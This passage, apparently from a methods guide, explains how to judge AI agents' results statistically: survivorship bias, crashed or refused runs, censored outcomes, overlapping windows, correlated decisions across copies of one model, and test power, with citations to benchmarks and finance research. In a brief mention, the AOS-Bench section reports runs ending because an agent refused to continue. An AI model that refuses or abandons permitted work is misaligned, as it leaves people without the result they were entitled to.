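The average across agents is −2.5%, although none of them has negative skill. An unlucky agent's record stops after its bad year, while a lucky agent runs for another year, which tends to dilute its early luck. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, expresses the error as a covariance:

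expected average result = α + cov(1/T, Σε)

Here α is the agent's true skill, T is the number of periods it runs, and Σε is its total luck over those periods. Bad luck shortens the record and makes 1/T larger, so the covariance between 1/T and Σε is negative, and it equals −2.5 points in the example. Weighting every year of every agent equally removes the error, because the 1,500 yearly results average zero.

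Linnainmaa's later estimates of reverse survivorship bias in mutual funds are roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year, according to *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013). Funds that didn't survive five years had an average measured alpha of about −4%, partly because of bad luck. After correcting for the bias, the published version of *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2013) still found that most funds had negative alphas, but about 12% had alphas above 2% a year after fees.

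The bias doesn't affect what investors earned, so an owner who put equal amounts into all the agents can use the full starting group's return without correction. The correction matters when the owner wants to estimate how many of the agents were good or decide whether to try a discarded one again.

Evaluators may mark down a surviving agent because others failed. Stambaugh argues in *Inference about Survivors* that the usual adjustment is generally too severe, and that survival should matter more when the cases share the same uncertainty. By that reasoning, the failure of 50 agents built on one language model should lower expectations for a 51st agent built on that model more than the failure of 50 unrelated agents would.

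### Runs that crash or never answer

A test run can end early because either the agent or the evaluator's equipment failed. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which a language model managed each of four companies. When a model's answer did not arrive, the simulator entered an order of zero and recorded a rule violation. In the first round, this happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions and eight of GPT-6 Luna's. The false zeros exaggerated the swings in orders and the number of violations.

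Luna's failures came from the account's limit of 20 requests a minute, and they stopped once the program stayed within it. DeepSeek still failed seven times after Amar raised the limit on answer length, because it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Amar recommends reporting separately how often an agent never decided. The cause also matters, because failures caused by the request limit are not evidence about Luna's judgement. But a purchasing agent that uses its whole allowance on reasoning leaves the warehouse without an order, so its deployment value should include the consequences.

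Benchmarks differ in how they treat missing runs. *SpatialBench* (2025) counts every crash as a failure, so an agent can lose points for a network fault it didn't cause. *Async-RBench* (2026) never scores a missing run as zero and repeats it only after a documented infrastructure fault. *FIRE* (2026) counts timeouts as failures and replaces an attempt only under a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, an evaluator can cite technical problems to justify repeating only the runs with disappointing results.

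Benchmarks can discard many runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) used 1,182 runs to get 768 scores for eight agents. It left out 349 because of interrupted connections, infrastructure faults, missing grades and similar problems, and another 65 because it kept only the three most recent valid runs for each agent and task. Incorrect answers, timeouts and running out of memory counted against the agent.

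The runs that finish may also be easier than the ones that don't. If each model call has a 0.1% chance of a fatal fault, 90% of runs with 100 calls finish, but only 37% of runs with 1,000 calls do. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), 33 of the 36 runs without a score came from the tier labelled "heavy". Two of the 36 ended because Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. A refusal is the agent's own behaviour, so excluding these runs makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

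### Counting every assigned run

In medicine, researchers often count every patient they assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. This is called *intention-to-treat* analysis. The same choice can reverse the ranking of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Runs completed | 70 | 95 |
| Successes | 56 | 67 |
| Success rate among completed runs | 80% | 71% |
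| Success rate among assigned runs | 56% | 67% |

An evaluator who doesn't know why runs are missing can still bound the results. A's success rate is 56% if all 30 of its missing runs would have failed and 86% if all would have succeeded. B's range is 67% to 72%. The ranges overlap, so either agent could be better. But if the evaluator finds from the logs that 20 of A's missing runs were timeouts, which count as failures, A's range shrinks to 56% to 66%, entirely below B's.

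Bounds like these require an outcome with a minimum and a maximum, but a share's return has no maximum. For outcomes without one, the evaluator can calculate how good the missing results would have to be to change the verdict, then judge whether that is plausible.

Whether a run times out also depends on how much time the evaluator allows. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing more time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, closed a gap of 20 percentage points between agent programs running the same model, GPT-5.4. If the owner has no deadline, counting slow runs as failures can understate how often the agent would complete the task.

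Some missing answers need a substitute value. In *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026), models rated 100 US shares each trading day, in batches of 25, and a program bought the top ten and sold the bottom ten short. If a model's answer was invalid, all 25 shares in the batch got a neutral score and the day stayed in the comparison. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read news with company names, 54 of its 964 answers were invalid at the minimal reasoning level and 14 at the next level up. Dropping the days with invalid answers would therefore have removed more of the record for the minimal level. More reasoning made Gemini's answers valid more often here, but it didn't reliably improve returns.

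### Outcomes that haven't happened yet

A result is *censored* if the evaluator has to stop observing before it is known, as with a forecast question that hasn't resolved. Suppose an agent has signed up 100 restaurants at different times, and the evaluator wants to know what share keep ordering for at least five months. So far, 39 have left and 15 have stayed for five months. The other 46 are still ordering but signed up less than five months ago, so their results are censored.

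Counting all 46 as successes gives 61%, which is too optimistic. Leaving them out gives 15 of 54, or 28%, which is too pessimistic, because a departure is known immediately while a five-month stay takes five months to confirm. The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each restaurant for as long as its record lasts:

| Month | Observed | Left | Record ends | Share staying that month | Estimated share still ordering |
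|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 14 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 75% | 41% |

If n restaurants are under observation in a month and d of them leave, the share staying is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the last column:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…(1 − d_t/n_t)

A restaurant that signed up two months ago therefore counts only in the first two rows. Linnainmaa handles funds similarly, counting a seven-year-old fund as a survivor for seven years and excluding it from later years.

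The estimate of 41% assumes that recent customers will behave as earlier ones did at the same point after signing up. This may be wrong if a new version of the agent signed up the recent customers, since the figures for months four and five come entirely from earlier customers. Without that assumption, the evaluator can say only that the final share will be between 15%, if all 46 leave in time, and 61%, if none do. The evaluator could instead use only restaurants that signed up at least five months ago, which avoids censoring but ignores recent customers.

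### Why long-held positions look better or worse

Early results can determine how long an agent holds a share, as they may have in Barton and colleagues' records. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% each day, and an agent sells after one day if the price has fallen and after two days otherwise. Of every four positions, on average, two lose 1%, one gains about 2%, and one roughly breaks even. The positions held for one day average −1% and those held for two days average +1%, although the price has no trend and the agent has no skill.

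If the agent sells its winners after one day instead, the signs reverse. The comparison depends on the selling rule and doesn't show whether holding longer helps.

To find out whether holding longer helps, the evaluator can compare the returns of the shares the agent sold and the shares it kept after a fixed moment, such as the end of the first day. In this example, both groups average zero on the second day, so selling neither helped nor hurt. Grouping positions by the holding time the agent planned at purchase, or assigning holding times at random, also avoids the problem.

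Customers who received six monthly messages from an agent may seem more loyal than those who received one, simply because a customer who leaves after a week can't receive six. To test whether the messages work, the company can randomly assign each customer a message schedule on the first day and count everyone under their assigned schedule, including those who leave before the second message.

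## Overlapping windows and correlated outcomes

Even when no results are missing, an evaluator may have less evidence than the number of rows suggests, because results can depend on one another in two ways. If an agent makes a decision every day and each is measured over a 60-day window, neighbouring windows cover mostly the same days. If an agent makes many decisions at once, a single event, such as a frost that ruins the tomato crop, can affect all their outcomes. The average may still be right in both cases, but the usual standard error is too small, so the evaluator will too often mistake luck for skill.

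### Counting the same day sixty times

Suppose an agent recommends the same share every trading day for 250 days. The evaluator scores each recommendation by how far the share beats its baseline over the next h days. If x is the difference on a single day, the score of the recommendation on day t is:

S_t = x_{t+1} + x_{t+2} + … + x_{t+h}

Let the daily differences be independent, with a standard deviation of σ. Each score then has a standard deviation of σ√h, and an evaluator who treats all N scores as independent divides this by √N:

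naive standard error = σ√h / √N

But each daily difference appears in h different scores, except near the ends of the record. The average score is therefore roughly h times the average daily difference, which has a standard error of σ/√N:

true standard error ≈ hσ / √N

The true standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of √h. For 60-day windows (h = 60), the factor is about 7.7, or 7.4 after allowing for the ends of the record. If σ is 1 percentage point, the naive standard error is 0.49 points and the true one is about 3.6. An average score of +1.5 points then appears to have a t-statistic of 3.1, but the correct value is 0.4.

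Two h-day windows that start k days apart share h − k days, so their scores have a correlation of 1 − k/h. For 60-day windows that start one day apart, this is 59/60, or 0.98. The 250 scores have an effective sample size of roughly four (250/60), meaning they contain about as much information as four independent scores.

The factor of √h applies in full only if the agent keeps making the same choice. If the agent switched between buying and selling at random, a shared day would raise one score and lower another, and the errors would mostly cancel. The factor also assumes that daily differences are independent. It is larger if good days tend to follow good days, and smaller if they tend to follow bad ones.

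Even a long record contains few separate long windows. *Accounting for News* (2026) notes that a decade contains about ten separate one-year periods but only five two-year ones. *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) found some predictability in returns over 12 months but none over 24, which is consistent with overlapping two-year returns containing little information.

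### Correcting for overlap when windows are few

Two common corrections estimate how strongly nearby scores move together. If γ_k is the covariance between scores k days apart, then approximately:

variance of the average = (γ₀ + 2w₁γ₁ + 2w₂γ₂ + … + 2w_Lγ_L) / N

The naive calculation keeps only γ₀. The *Hansen-Hodrick* correction (1980) adds every covariance up to L = h − 1 at full weight (w = 1). It stops there because windows that start h or more days apart share no days. The estimated covariances are noisy, and their sum can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Jegadeesh and Karceski got a negative sum in 2% to 4% of their simulation runs in *Long-Run Performance Evaluation* (2004), and they discarded those runs.

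The *Newey-West* correction, from 1987, prevents negative variance estimates by giving less weight to covariances between scores that are further apart, using the weights w_k = 1 − k/(L + 1). But with 60-day windows and L = 59, these weights produce an estimate that is only two-thirds of the true variance, even if the evaluator knows every covariance exactly. The standard error is then 18% too small, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 11%. Raising L reduces this bias, but a short record has few pairs of scores far enough apart to estimate the extra covariances.

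A short record also makes the estimated covariances too low, because the evaluator has to measure them around the sample average, which shifts with the chance variation in that record. If the evaluator added the covariances for every possible distance at full weight, the estimated variance would be exactly zero.

One remedy is to require a larger t-statistic. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) simulated data with no effect and found that tests with Newey-West standard errors needed thresholds between 2.13 and 2.73, depending on the horizon, instead of 1.96. *Fixed-b* tests build in such an adjustment by treating L as a fixed fraction of the record. In simulations with 200 observations, *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021) found these tests the most accurate for stationary series, whose average and variability stay the same over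 time. But *Simultaneous Bandwidths Determination for DK-HAC Estimators and Long-Run Variance Estimation* (2021) found that the false-positive rate of fixed-b tests can drop almost to zero when a series isn't stationary. A test that strict will probably miss real effects too. An agent's results are unlikely to be stationary if its owner changes its model or workload halfway through.

*Block resampling* (or the block bootstrap) avoids estimating the covariances one by one. The evaluator cuts the record into blocks of consecutive scores, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the old one, and calculates its average. The spread of the averages over thousands of repetitions gives the standard error. Resampling preserves the dependence within each block but breaks it where two blocks meet. With 60-day windows, 60-day blocks understate the variance by a third,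 as Newey-West does with 59 lags, so the blocks should be longer than the windows.

For horizons longer than a quarter, *Accounting for News* uses blocks one quarter longer than the horizon. A two-year outcome needs blocks of nine quarters, and a decade contains just over four of them. Resampling four non-overlapping blocks can produce only 35 different combinations, so even thousands of repetitions give at most 35 different averages. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) finds overlapping blocks somewhat more accurate, though often by very little, and warns that the results can be sensitive to block length. *Squeezed Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) applied both Newey-West and block resampling to a series of overlapping 36-month results, and the resampling was somewhat less conclusive for several comparisons.

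Blocks can also preserve the effect being tested. When the question is whether one series predicts another, a block of paired values keeps the link between earlier values of the first and later values of the second. *The Reconfiguration Premium* rejected such a design because the data meant to have no effect still contained it, which raised the significance thresholds so high that no result was significant.

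The simplest correction is to keep only every sixtieth decision, so that no windows overlap. This leaves four or five of the 250 decisions. An ordinary t-test is then valid if the results are roughly normal, but with four results the threshold for the t-statistic is 3.18 instead of about 2. The answer also depends on which of the 60 possible starting days is used, so the evaluator should choose it beforehand.

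If the outcome is visible every day, it is better to analyse the daily differences directly, as the rebalanced method does with monthly ones. The 250 windows cover 309 days, which is enough to estimate σ well. The standard error of the 60-day effect is still about 3.4 points, because about a year of data contains too little information to reduce it further, but the evaluator can calculate it reliably. Daily analysis isn't possible if the outcome, such as whether a restaurant renews its contract, appears only at the end of the window.

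### When overlap leaks the answer

Overlapping windows can also make an agent overrate its own work. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had AI agents build models to predict 20-day returns on futures contracts. The agents could hold back part of their training data to check the models, and many reported the correlation between predictions and outcomes on that part. Bencsik and colleagues then measured the same correlation on later data.

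In 28 runs, the agent tested its model on randomly chosen days that it had held back from training. The days just before and after them stayed in the training data, and their outcomes covered almost the same 20 days, so the training data nearly contained the test answers. In 26 of these runs, the agent reported a correlation more than 0.2 above the one measured later. The later correlations were typically only about 0.11. Reported correlations were usually accurate in the 115 runs that tested the model on days in time order. A gap between the training and test days that is longer than the outcome window removes the overlap. When the instructions required a gap, no agent overstated its result by more than 0.05.

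### Cases that share the same events

Suppose now that an agent makes N decisions on one day, each about a different company. Every result has a variance of σ², and any two results have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

variance of the sum = Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²

Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average:

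standard error = (σ / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1)r)

The first part is the usual standard error, and the second is the factor by which it is too small. In an example from Kothari and Warner with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is √2.98, or 1.73. A correlation that small between two companies would be hard to notice, but with 100 cases it raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to about 26%.

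The same formula gives the effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If r is positive, N_eff approaches 1/r as N grows but can't exceed it. The inequality N / (1 + (N − 1)r) < 1/r simplifies to r < 1, which is true unless the results are perfectly correlated.

| Number of decisions | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
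| Upper limit (1/r) | 50 | 10 | 1.4 |

When the average correlation between pairs of outcomes, r, is 0.1, going from 100 decisions to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent result. To gain more, the evaluator has to lower r, for example by collecting decisions from different years and industries. Pairs with little in common bring the average down.

The two kinds of dependence can occur together. Suppose an agent recommends 100 shares every day for 250 days, with 60-day windows and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of different shares over the same days. The overlap divides the effective sample size by 60, and the shared events divide it by 10.9. The 25,000 recommendations carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

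### False positives in finance research

Comparing each share with a similar one removes only some of this correlation. Kothari and Warner infer from Mitchell and Stafford's estimates that one-year abnormal returns after the same kind of event have an average correlation of about 0.02 to 0.03. The returns are correlated because the windows overlap, mergers and share sales come in waves, and events are concentrated in some industries. Correlations also tend to increase with the horizon.

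With 500 cases and a correlation of 0.03, a standard error that assumes independence is four times too small, which matches the largest overstatement Mitchell and Stafford found. Once they allowed for the correlation, almost no reliable abnormal performance remained in their samples of mergers, share sales and repurchases. They concluded that most of the recent evidence for long-run abnormal returns was largely irrelevant because the studies had assumed independence.

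Kothari and Warner's 1997 simulations sometimes produced false-positive rates over 30%, but they don't show how much of that came from correlation. Jegadeesh and Karceski tested this directly. They first used randomly drawn companies to set thresholds that gave an ordinary t-test a false-positive rate of about 5%. Then they applied the same thresholds to samples of 200 companies from only one or two industries, still with no real effect present. Over five-year windows, the false-positive rate rose to about 35% (26.2% false findings of bad performance and 9.2% of good performance). By the formula above, an average correlation of only 0.017 would be enough to produce a rate that high.

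Lyon, Barber and Tsai (1999), in *Improved Methods for Tests of Long-Run Abnormal Stock Returns*, found the same weakness in more careful tests. The cohort method, with improved baselines and significance tests, and the rebalanced method both worked well in random samples but were often unreliable in nonrandom ones. One of the cohort tests compares the real result with the results of many randomly chosen groups of similar companies. If the real companies are mostly oil producers and the random ones come from every industry, the random groups' averages vary too little, and an ordinary swing in the oil price looks like an effect. To avoid this, the random groups have to share whatever makes the outcomes of the real cases move together.

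Agents don't choose at random either. A purchasing agent may deal mostly with restaurants in one city, and a trading agent may prefer software companies. An evaluator who checks a test only on random cases will therefore underestimate the test's false-positive rate.

Jegadeesh and Karceski's method handles both kinds of dependence. They average the long-run results of all events in the same month, then apply a version of the Hansen-Hodrick correction to the series of monthly cohorts. For five-year windows, this requires estimating one variance and 59 covariances, compared with 20,100 if every variance and covariance among 200 companies were estimated separately. In the one- or two-industry samples, the false-positive rate was 9.5%, and a version that lets the variability change from month to month lowered it to 2.9%.

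The standard thresholds still don't work for these tests. For 200 random companies and three-year windows, the first version needed thresholds of −1.75 and 1.55 instead of −1.96 and 1.96. Jegadeesh and Karceski found these thresholds by simulation. An evaluator would have to repeat the simulation for a different kind of record. Their data covered 21.5 years, enough for only four separate five-year windows.

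### What the rebalanced method leaves unsolved

The rebalanced method doesn't need an estimate of r, because the variation in the monthly averages already reflects the correlation between cases. This is why Mitchell and Stafford recommend the method.

It was still unreliable in Lyon, Barber and Tsai's nonrandom samples, and Kothari and Warner say the reasons are unclear. The usual standard error also assumes that one month's result doesn't help predict the next. Kothari and Warner find this reasonable for shares, because in an efficient market investors would already have traded on any such pattern. But many business results change slowly, so a restaurant that orders less than usual in May will probably do so in June as well.

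Suppose each month's result has a correlation of φ with the previous month's, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further month. In a long record, the standard error is then too small by a factor of:

√((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

When the month-to-month autocorrelation φ is 0.8, the standard error is three times what it would be if the months were independent, so 36 monthly results give about as much information as four independent ones. The evaluator has removed the correlation between cases but still needs Newey-West standard errors or block resampling to account for the correlation between months, and has the equivalent of only a few independent months to work from.

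### Trades made on the same day

For agents that trade many times a day, evaluators often treat the day as the unit of evidence. *Clustered* standard errors do this by adding up the errors within each day before squaring them:

standard error = √(sum over days of (sum of that day's errors)²) / N

An error here is a trade's result minus the overall average. The clustered standard error is three times the naive one if nine trades a day always gain or lose together, and about equal to it if the trades are independent.

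Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, used clustered errors and resampled whole days to evaluate four agents that their company operates. The busiest agent closed 1,507 trades on 163 active days, about nine a day, and typically held each position for three hours. Another held its positions for a median of 57 hours, so its trades also overlap with those of the next few days, and grouping by single days can leave much of the dependence in place. The blocks of days used for such an agent have to be longer than its holding periods.

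Groups of agents can also differ simply because they traded on different days. After checking when each group had traded, Barton and colleagues withdrew two earlier claims that only certain agents were profitable.

### Ten agents or 1.4?

Copies of one model often respond to the same news in the same way. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in Barton and colleagues' first fleet bought the same cryptocurrency within one hour. All of them ran on the same language model. An evaluator who measures those purchases over the following week has 1,544 results, but they all depend on how one price moved that week.

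Bencsik and colleagues cite an estimate that ten agents built on the same model are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They ran ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in a simulated prediction market. The copies answered questions with one right and one wrong option, and bet on their answers. Over many questions, the errors of any two copies had an average correlation of 0.70:

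N_eff = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

With 5 to 40 copies, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference within the margin of error.

Mixing models from different families helped somewhat. The average correlation between families was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity within a family to *preference optimization*, a training step that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of 8-billion-parameter models, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version.

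The figure of 1.4 shouldn't be applied directly to trading agents. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where models with similar training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes. The questions also had known answers, so the agents were recalling facts rather than forecasting. Each copy also saw the market price before it bet. When copies of Llama answered separately, their correlation was 0.59, which makes ten of them equivalent to 1.6 independent copies.

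*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. The errors in the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The result barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

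Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation because an error is the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who say 50% before every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects outcomes that nobody could have predicted. These shared surprises reduce an evaluator's evidence just as much as shared mistakes do.

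### Many runs of one history

Testing an agent repeatedly on the same period also has this limit. Suppose an agent's yearly result has a standard deviation of 10 points from market conditions and 5 points from chance differences between runs. The variances are 100 and 25, which add up to 125. All runs in the same year share the variance from market conditions, so the correlation between their results is 100/125, or 0.8.

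| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run in one year | 11.2 points |
| 100 runs in one year | 10.0 points |
| 1 run in each of four independent years | 5.6 points |

Repeated runs are still useful for comparing models on the same history, since two runs of one model in Wang's test ended 5.2 points apart on average when only the random seed changed. But they can't show how the agent would perform in a different market.

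Bencsik and colleagues give an extreme example of how much results can depend on the test period. They tested the models that their agents had built on a practice period and then on four later rounds of about a year each. In the practice period, 96% of the valid runs had a negative score, meaning that the predictions tended to point the wrong way. But 98% of the runs had a positive score in all four later rounds. An evaluator with only the practice period would have seen negative scores in more than 170 runs.

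## How much evidence a long-run comparison needs

Once evaluators know how many independent results a record is equivalent to, they can use simple arithmetic to find the smallest advantage they could reliably detect from it. For agents that make long-run decisions, a reliable comparison often requires a record longer than the agent's working life.

### Years of returns, months of service

Suppose an agent beats its baseline by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation, or *volatility*, of 10 points. The ratio of the two is 0.5. After Y years the standard error of the average is 10/√Y, so:

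expected t-statistic = (average yearly difference / volatility) × √Y = 0.5√Y

This reaches 2 after 16 years. But the actual t-statistic varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, so even after 16 years the test has only about an even chance of detecting the advantage. For 80% power, the expected value has to be 0.84 above the threshold of 1.96, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average only 20% of the time. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the time needed is therefore:

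years = ((1.96 + 0.84) / ratio)²

| Yearly difference / volatility | Years until expected t is 2 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Measuring the same returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the time a comparison needs. There are more observations, but the average daily advantage is much smaller compared with the daily noise, and the two effects cancel. Spreading money over more independent choices does shorten the time, because it reduces volatility. With four times as many choices, each as good as before, an agent doubles its ratio of average advantage to volatility and needs a quarter of the time.

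In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) tested a rule that buys assets whose prices have been rising. The rule gained 55% between 2017 and 2025. Its *Sharpe ratio*, the same kind of ratio but usually with Treasury bills as the baseline, was 0.49, so nine years gave a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same years, so a profit alone is weak evidence of skill.

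Few language models stay in service for two years. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic retired a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated exactly one year earlier and a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was 16 months old, according to an earlier copy of its *Model deprecations* page. In the current copy, Anthropic guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down its November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 and its March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, when they will be about 17 and 12 months old.

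Over 16 months, a test of an agent with a ratio of 0.5 has about a 9% chance of finding a difference. The chance would be 5% if the agent had no advantage, so the result hardly depends on whether the agent is good. An owner can still evaluate a series of versions as one policy, such as "always use the supplier's newest model", but that doesn't show which version was responsible for the result.

### How many forecasts are enough

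Forecasts can provide evidence faster, because an agent can answer hundreds of separate questions in a year. *Foresight Arena*, the forecasting benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published in April 2026, compares each forecast with the price on the prediction market Polymarket. Its *Alpha Score* subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's:

A = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

Here b is the market price at the deadline, p is the agent's probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. An agent that copies the market scores zero. If the market price is 0.6 and the agent's probability is 0.8, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between agent and market.

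To find the noise in a score, expand the squares. Since x² cancels, A = b² − p² − 2x(b − p). Only x is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. Therefore:

variance of A = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

In the example the standard deviation is 0.16, four times the expected score. The number of independent questions needed follows in the same way as the number of years:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / edge)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

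The threshold is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a one-sided test, which tests only whether an agent beats the market. They assume true probabilities of 50% and a typical gap of 15 points between agent and market, which reduces the formula for the number of questions to 0.139 / edge². Detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power then requires about 350 questions, or 50 rounds of seven. A two-sided test would require about 440. An edge of 0.008 requires about 2,200 questions, and an edge of 0.003 about 15,500. At 200 rounds a year, which they consider achievable, 15,500 questions would take eleven years.

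The largest of these figures may be too high, because they are based on a 15-point gap between the agent and the market even when the agent's edge is tiny. An agent with accurate probabilities that differ from the market's by 5 points has an edge of only 0.0025, but its scores are also less noisy. It needs about 2,500 questions, compared with 22,000 for an agent with the same edge and a 15-point gap.

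Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report simulated results, although their tables use the names of real models. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the market price. Over about 350 questions, these agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These results illustrate the formula but are not evidence about any real model.

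The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the scores have an average correlation of 0.02, 350 questions provide only as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the smallest edge the test can reliably detect rises from 0.02 to 0.056. More questions of the same kind would add little. Correlation is less of a problem if it occurs only within rounds. If the seven scores in each round have a correlation of 0.5 and different rounds are independent, the 350 questions provide as much information as about 88 independent ones, and every further round adds new information.

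### Power over one, three and five years

Ang and Zhang measured how power changes with the length of the window. They drew 250 random samples of 1,000 US companies, with starting months between 1980 and 1992, and added an artificial gain or loss to every company's returns. The table shows how often each test detected the change. The cohort results use the baseline that worked best, a single similar company whose past returns had moved most closely with the studied company's. The rebalanced results use the three-factor regression that gives more weight to months with more companies.

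| Window | Cohort, t-test: 10% loss / gain | Cohort, sign test: 10% loss / gain | Rebalanced: 10% loss / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 97% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Three years | 36% / 64% | 95% / 86% | 65% / 92% |
| Five years | 10% / 38% | 59% / 67% | 15% / 81% |

Power falls because the total effect stays at 10 points while the noise grows. The standard deviation of a single company's result rises from 78 points over one year to 275 over five, so the standard error for 1,000 companies rises from 2.5 points to 8.7. At long horizons, the figures for the rebalanced method make it look somewhat better than it is, because Ang and Zhang spread the 10-point effect over the months, and compounding turned it into a loss of 16% or a gain of 18% over five years.

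A longer window can help if the agent has a lasting advantage rather than a one-time effect. An advantage of 10 points a year adds up to about 30 points over three years and 50 over five. The total advantage grows from 4.1 standard errors after one year to 5.7 after three, but only to 5.8 after five.

At five years, the rebalanced test detected gains far more often than losses. It rarely reported an effect when there was none (4% of samples), so the likely reason is that the baseline was slightly too low, which would make gains look larger and losses look smaller.

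The *sign test* counts how many companies beat their matches, regardless of the margin. It has high power here because huge winners count no more than other winners. But Ang and Zhang gave every company the same gain or loss, which suits a test of the typical case. If an agent's whole advantage came from three hugely successful purchases out of a hundred, the sign test would probably miss it.

With 200 companies and a five-year window, the best skewness-adjusted t-test detected a 20% loss only 13.6% of the time, compared with 62.8% with 1,000 companies. The sign test detected it 41.2% of the time with 200 companies. The effect of sample size partly reconciles two earlier positions. Loughran and Ritter had criticised the rebalanced method for low power, while Mitchell and Stafford found 99% power to detect a 15% effect over three years, but with samples of 2,000 companies.

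High power is useless if a test also detects effects that don't exist. When Ang and Zhang added a fourth factor for recent price trends, the rebalanced test detected an effect in up to 94% of the five-year samples that contained no added effect. Their samples were also random, so a test of an agent whose 1,000 decisions cluster in a few industries and months has less power than the table suggests, once the evaluator corrects for the dependence between decisions.

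### What published trading tests contain

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, November 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Zhang *pre-registered* the audit, that is, fixed the list of papers, the questions, the predictions and the analysis before looking at the answers. Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test. The median test period was 12 months, and a quarter of the papers that gave a period used six months or less. Of the tests, 51% left out trading costs, and only 9% of the papers adjusted a result for how many things the researchers had tried.

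Zhang correctly predicted the short test periods and the lack of protection against models remembering the test period. Three other predictions failed:

- **Reporting of tries.** Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to say how many strategies or settings the researchers had tried, and fewer than 5% to adjust for it. The actual figures were 40% and 9%. However, 13 of the 23 papers that only gave a count were counting repeated runs of one setting. Without those, the 40% falls to 23%.
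- **Short tests and high returns.** Zhang expected shorter tests to report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers gave a usable figure in their abstract or conclusion, and among them the relationship was weak and not significant.
- **Costs and returns.** Zhang expected papers that ignored costs to report higher Sharpe ratios. The medians were 3.46 without costs and 1.62 with them, but only two papers were in the first group.

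The last two failures are weak evidence about whether the predictions were true, since tests this small would miss all but very strong relationships. The percentages come from one collection of papers, not a random sample, and language models coded the papers. A second, blind round of coding on 18 papers matched the first at least 89% of the time on each question compared.

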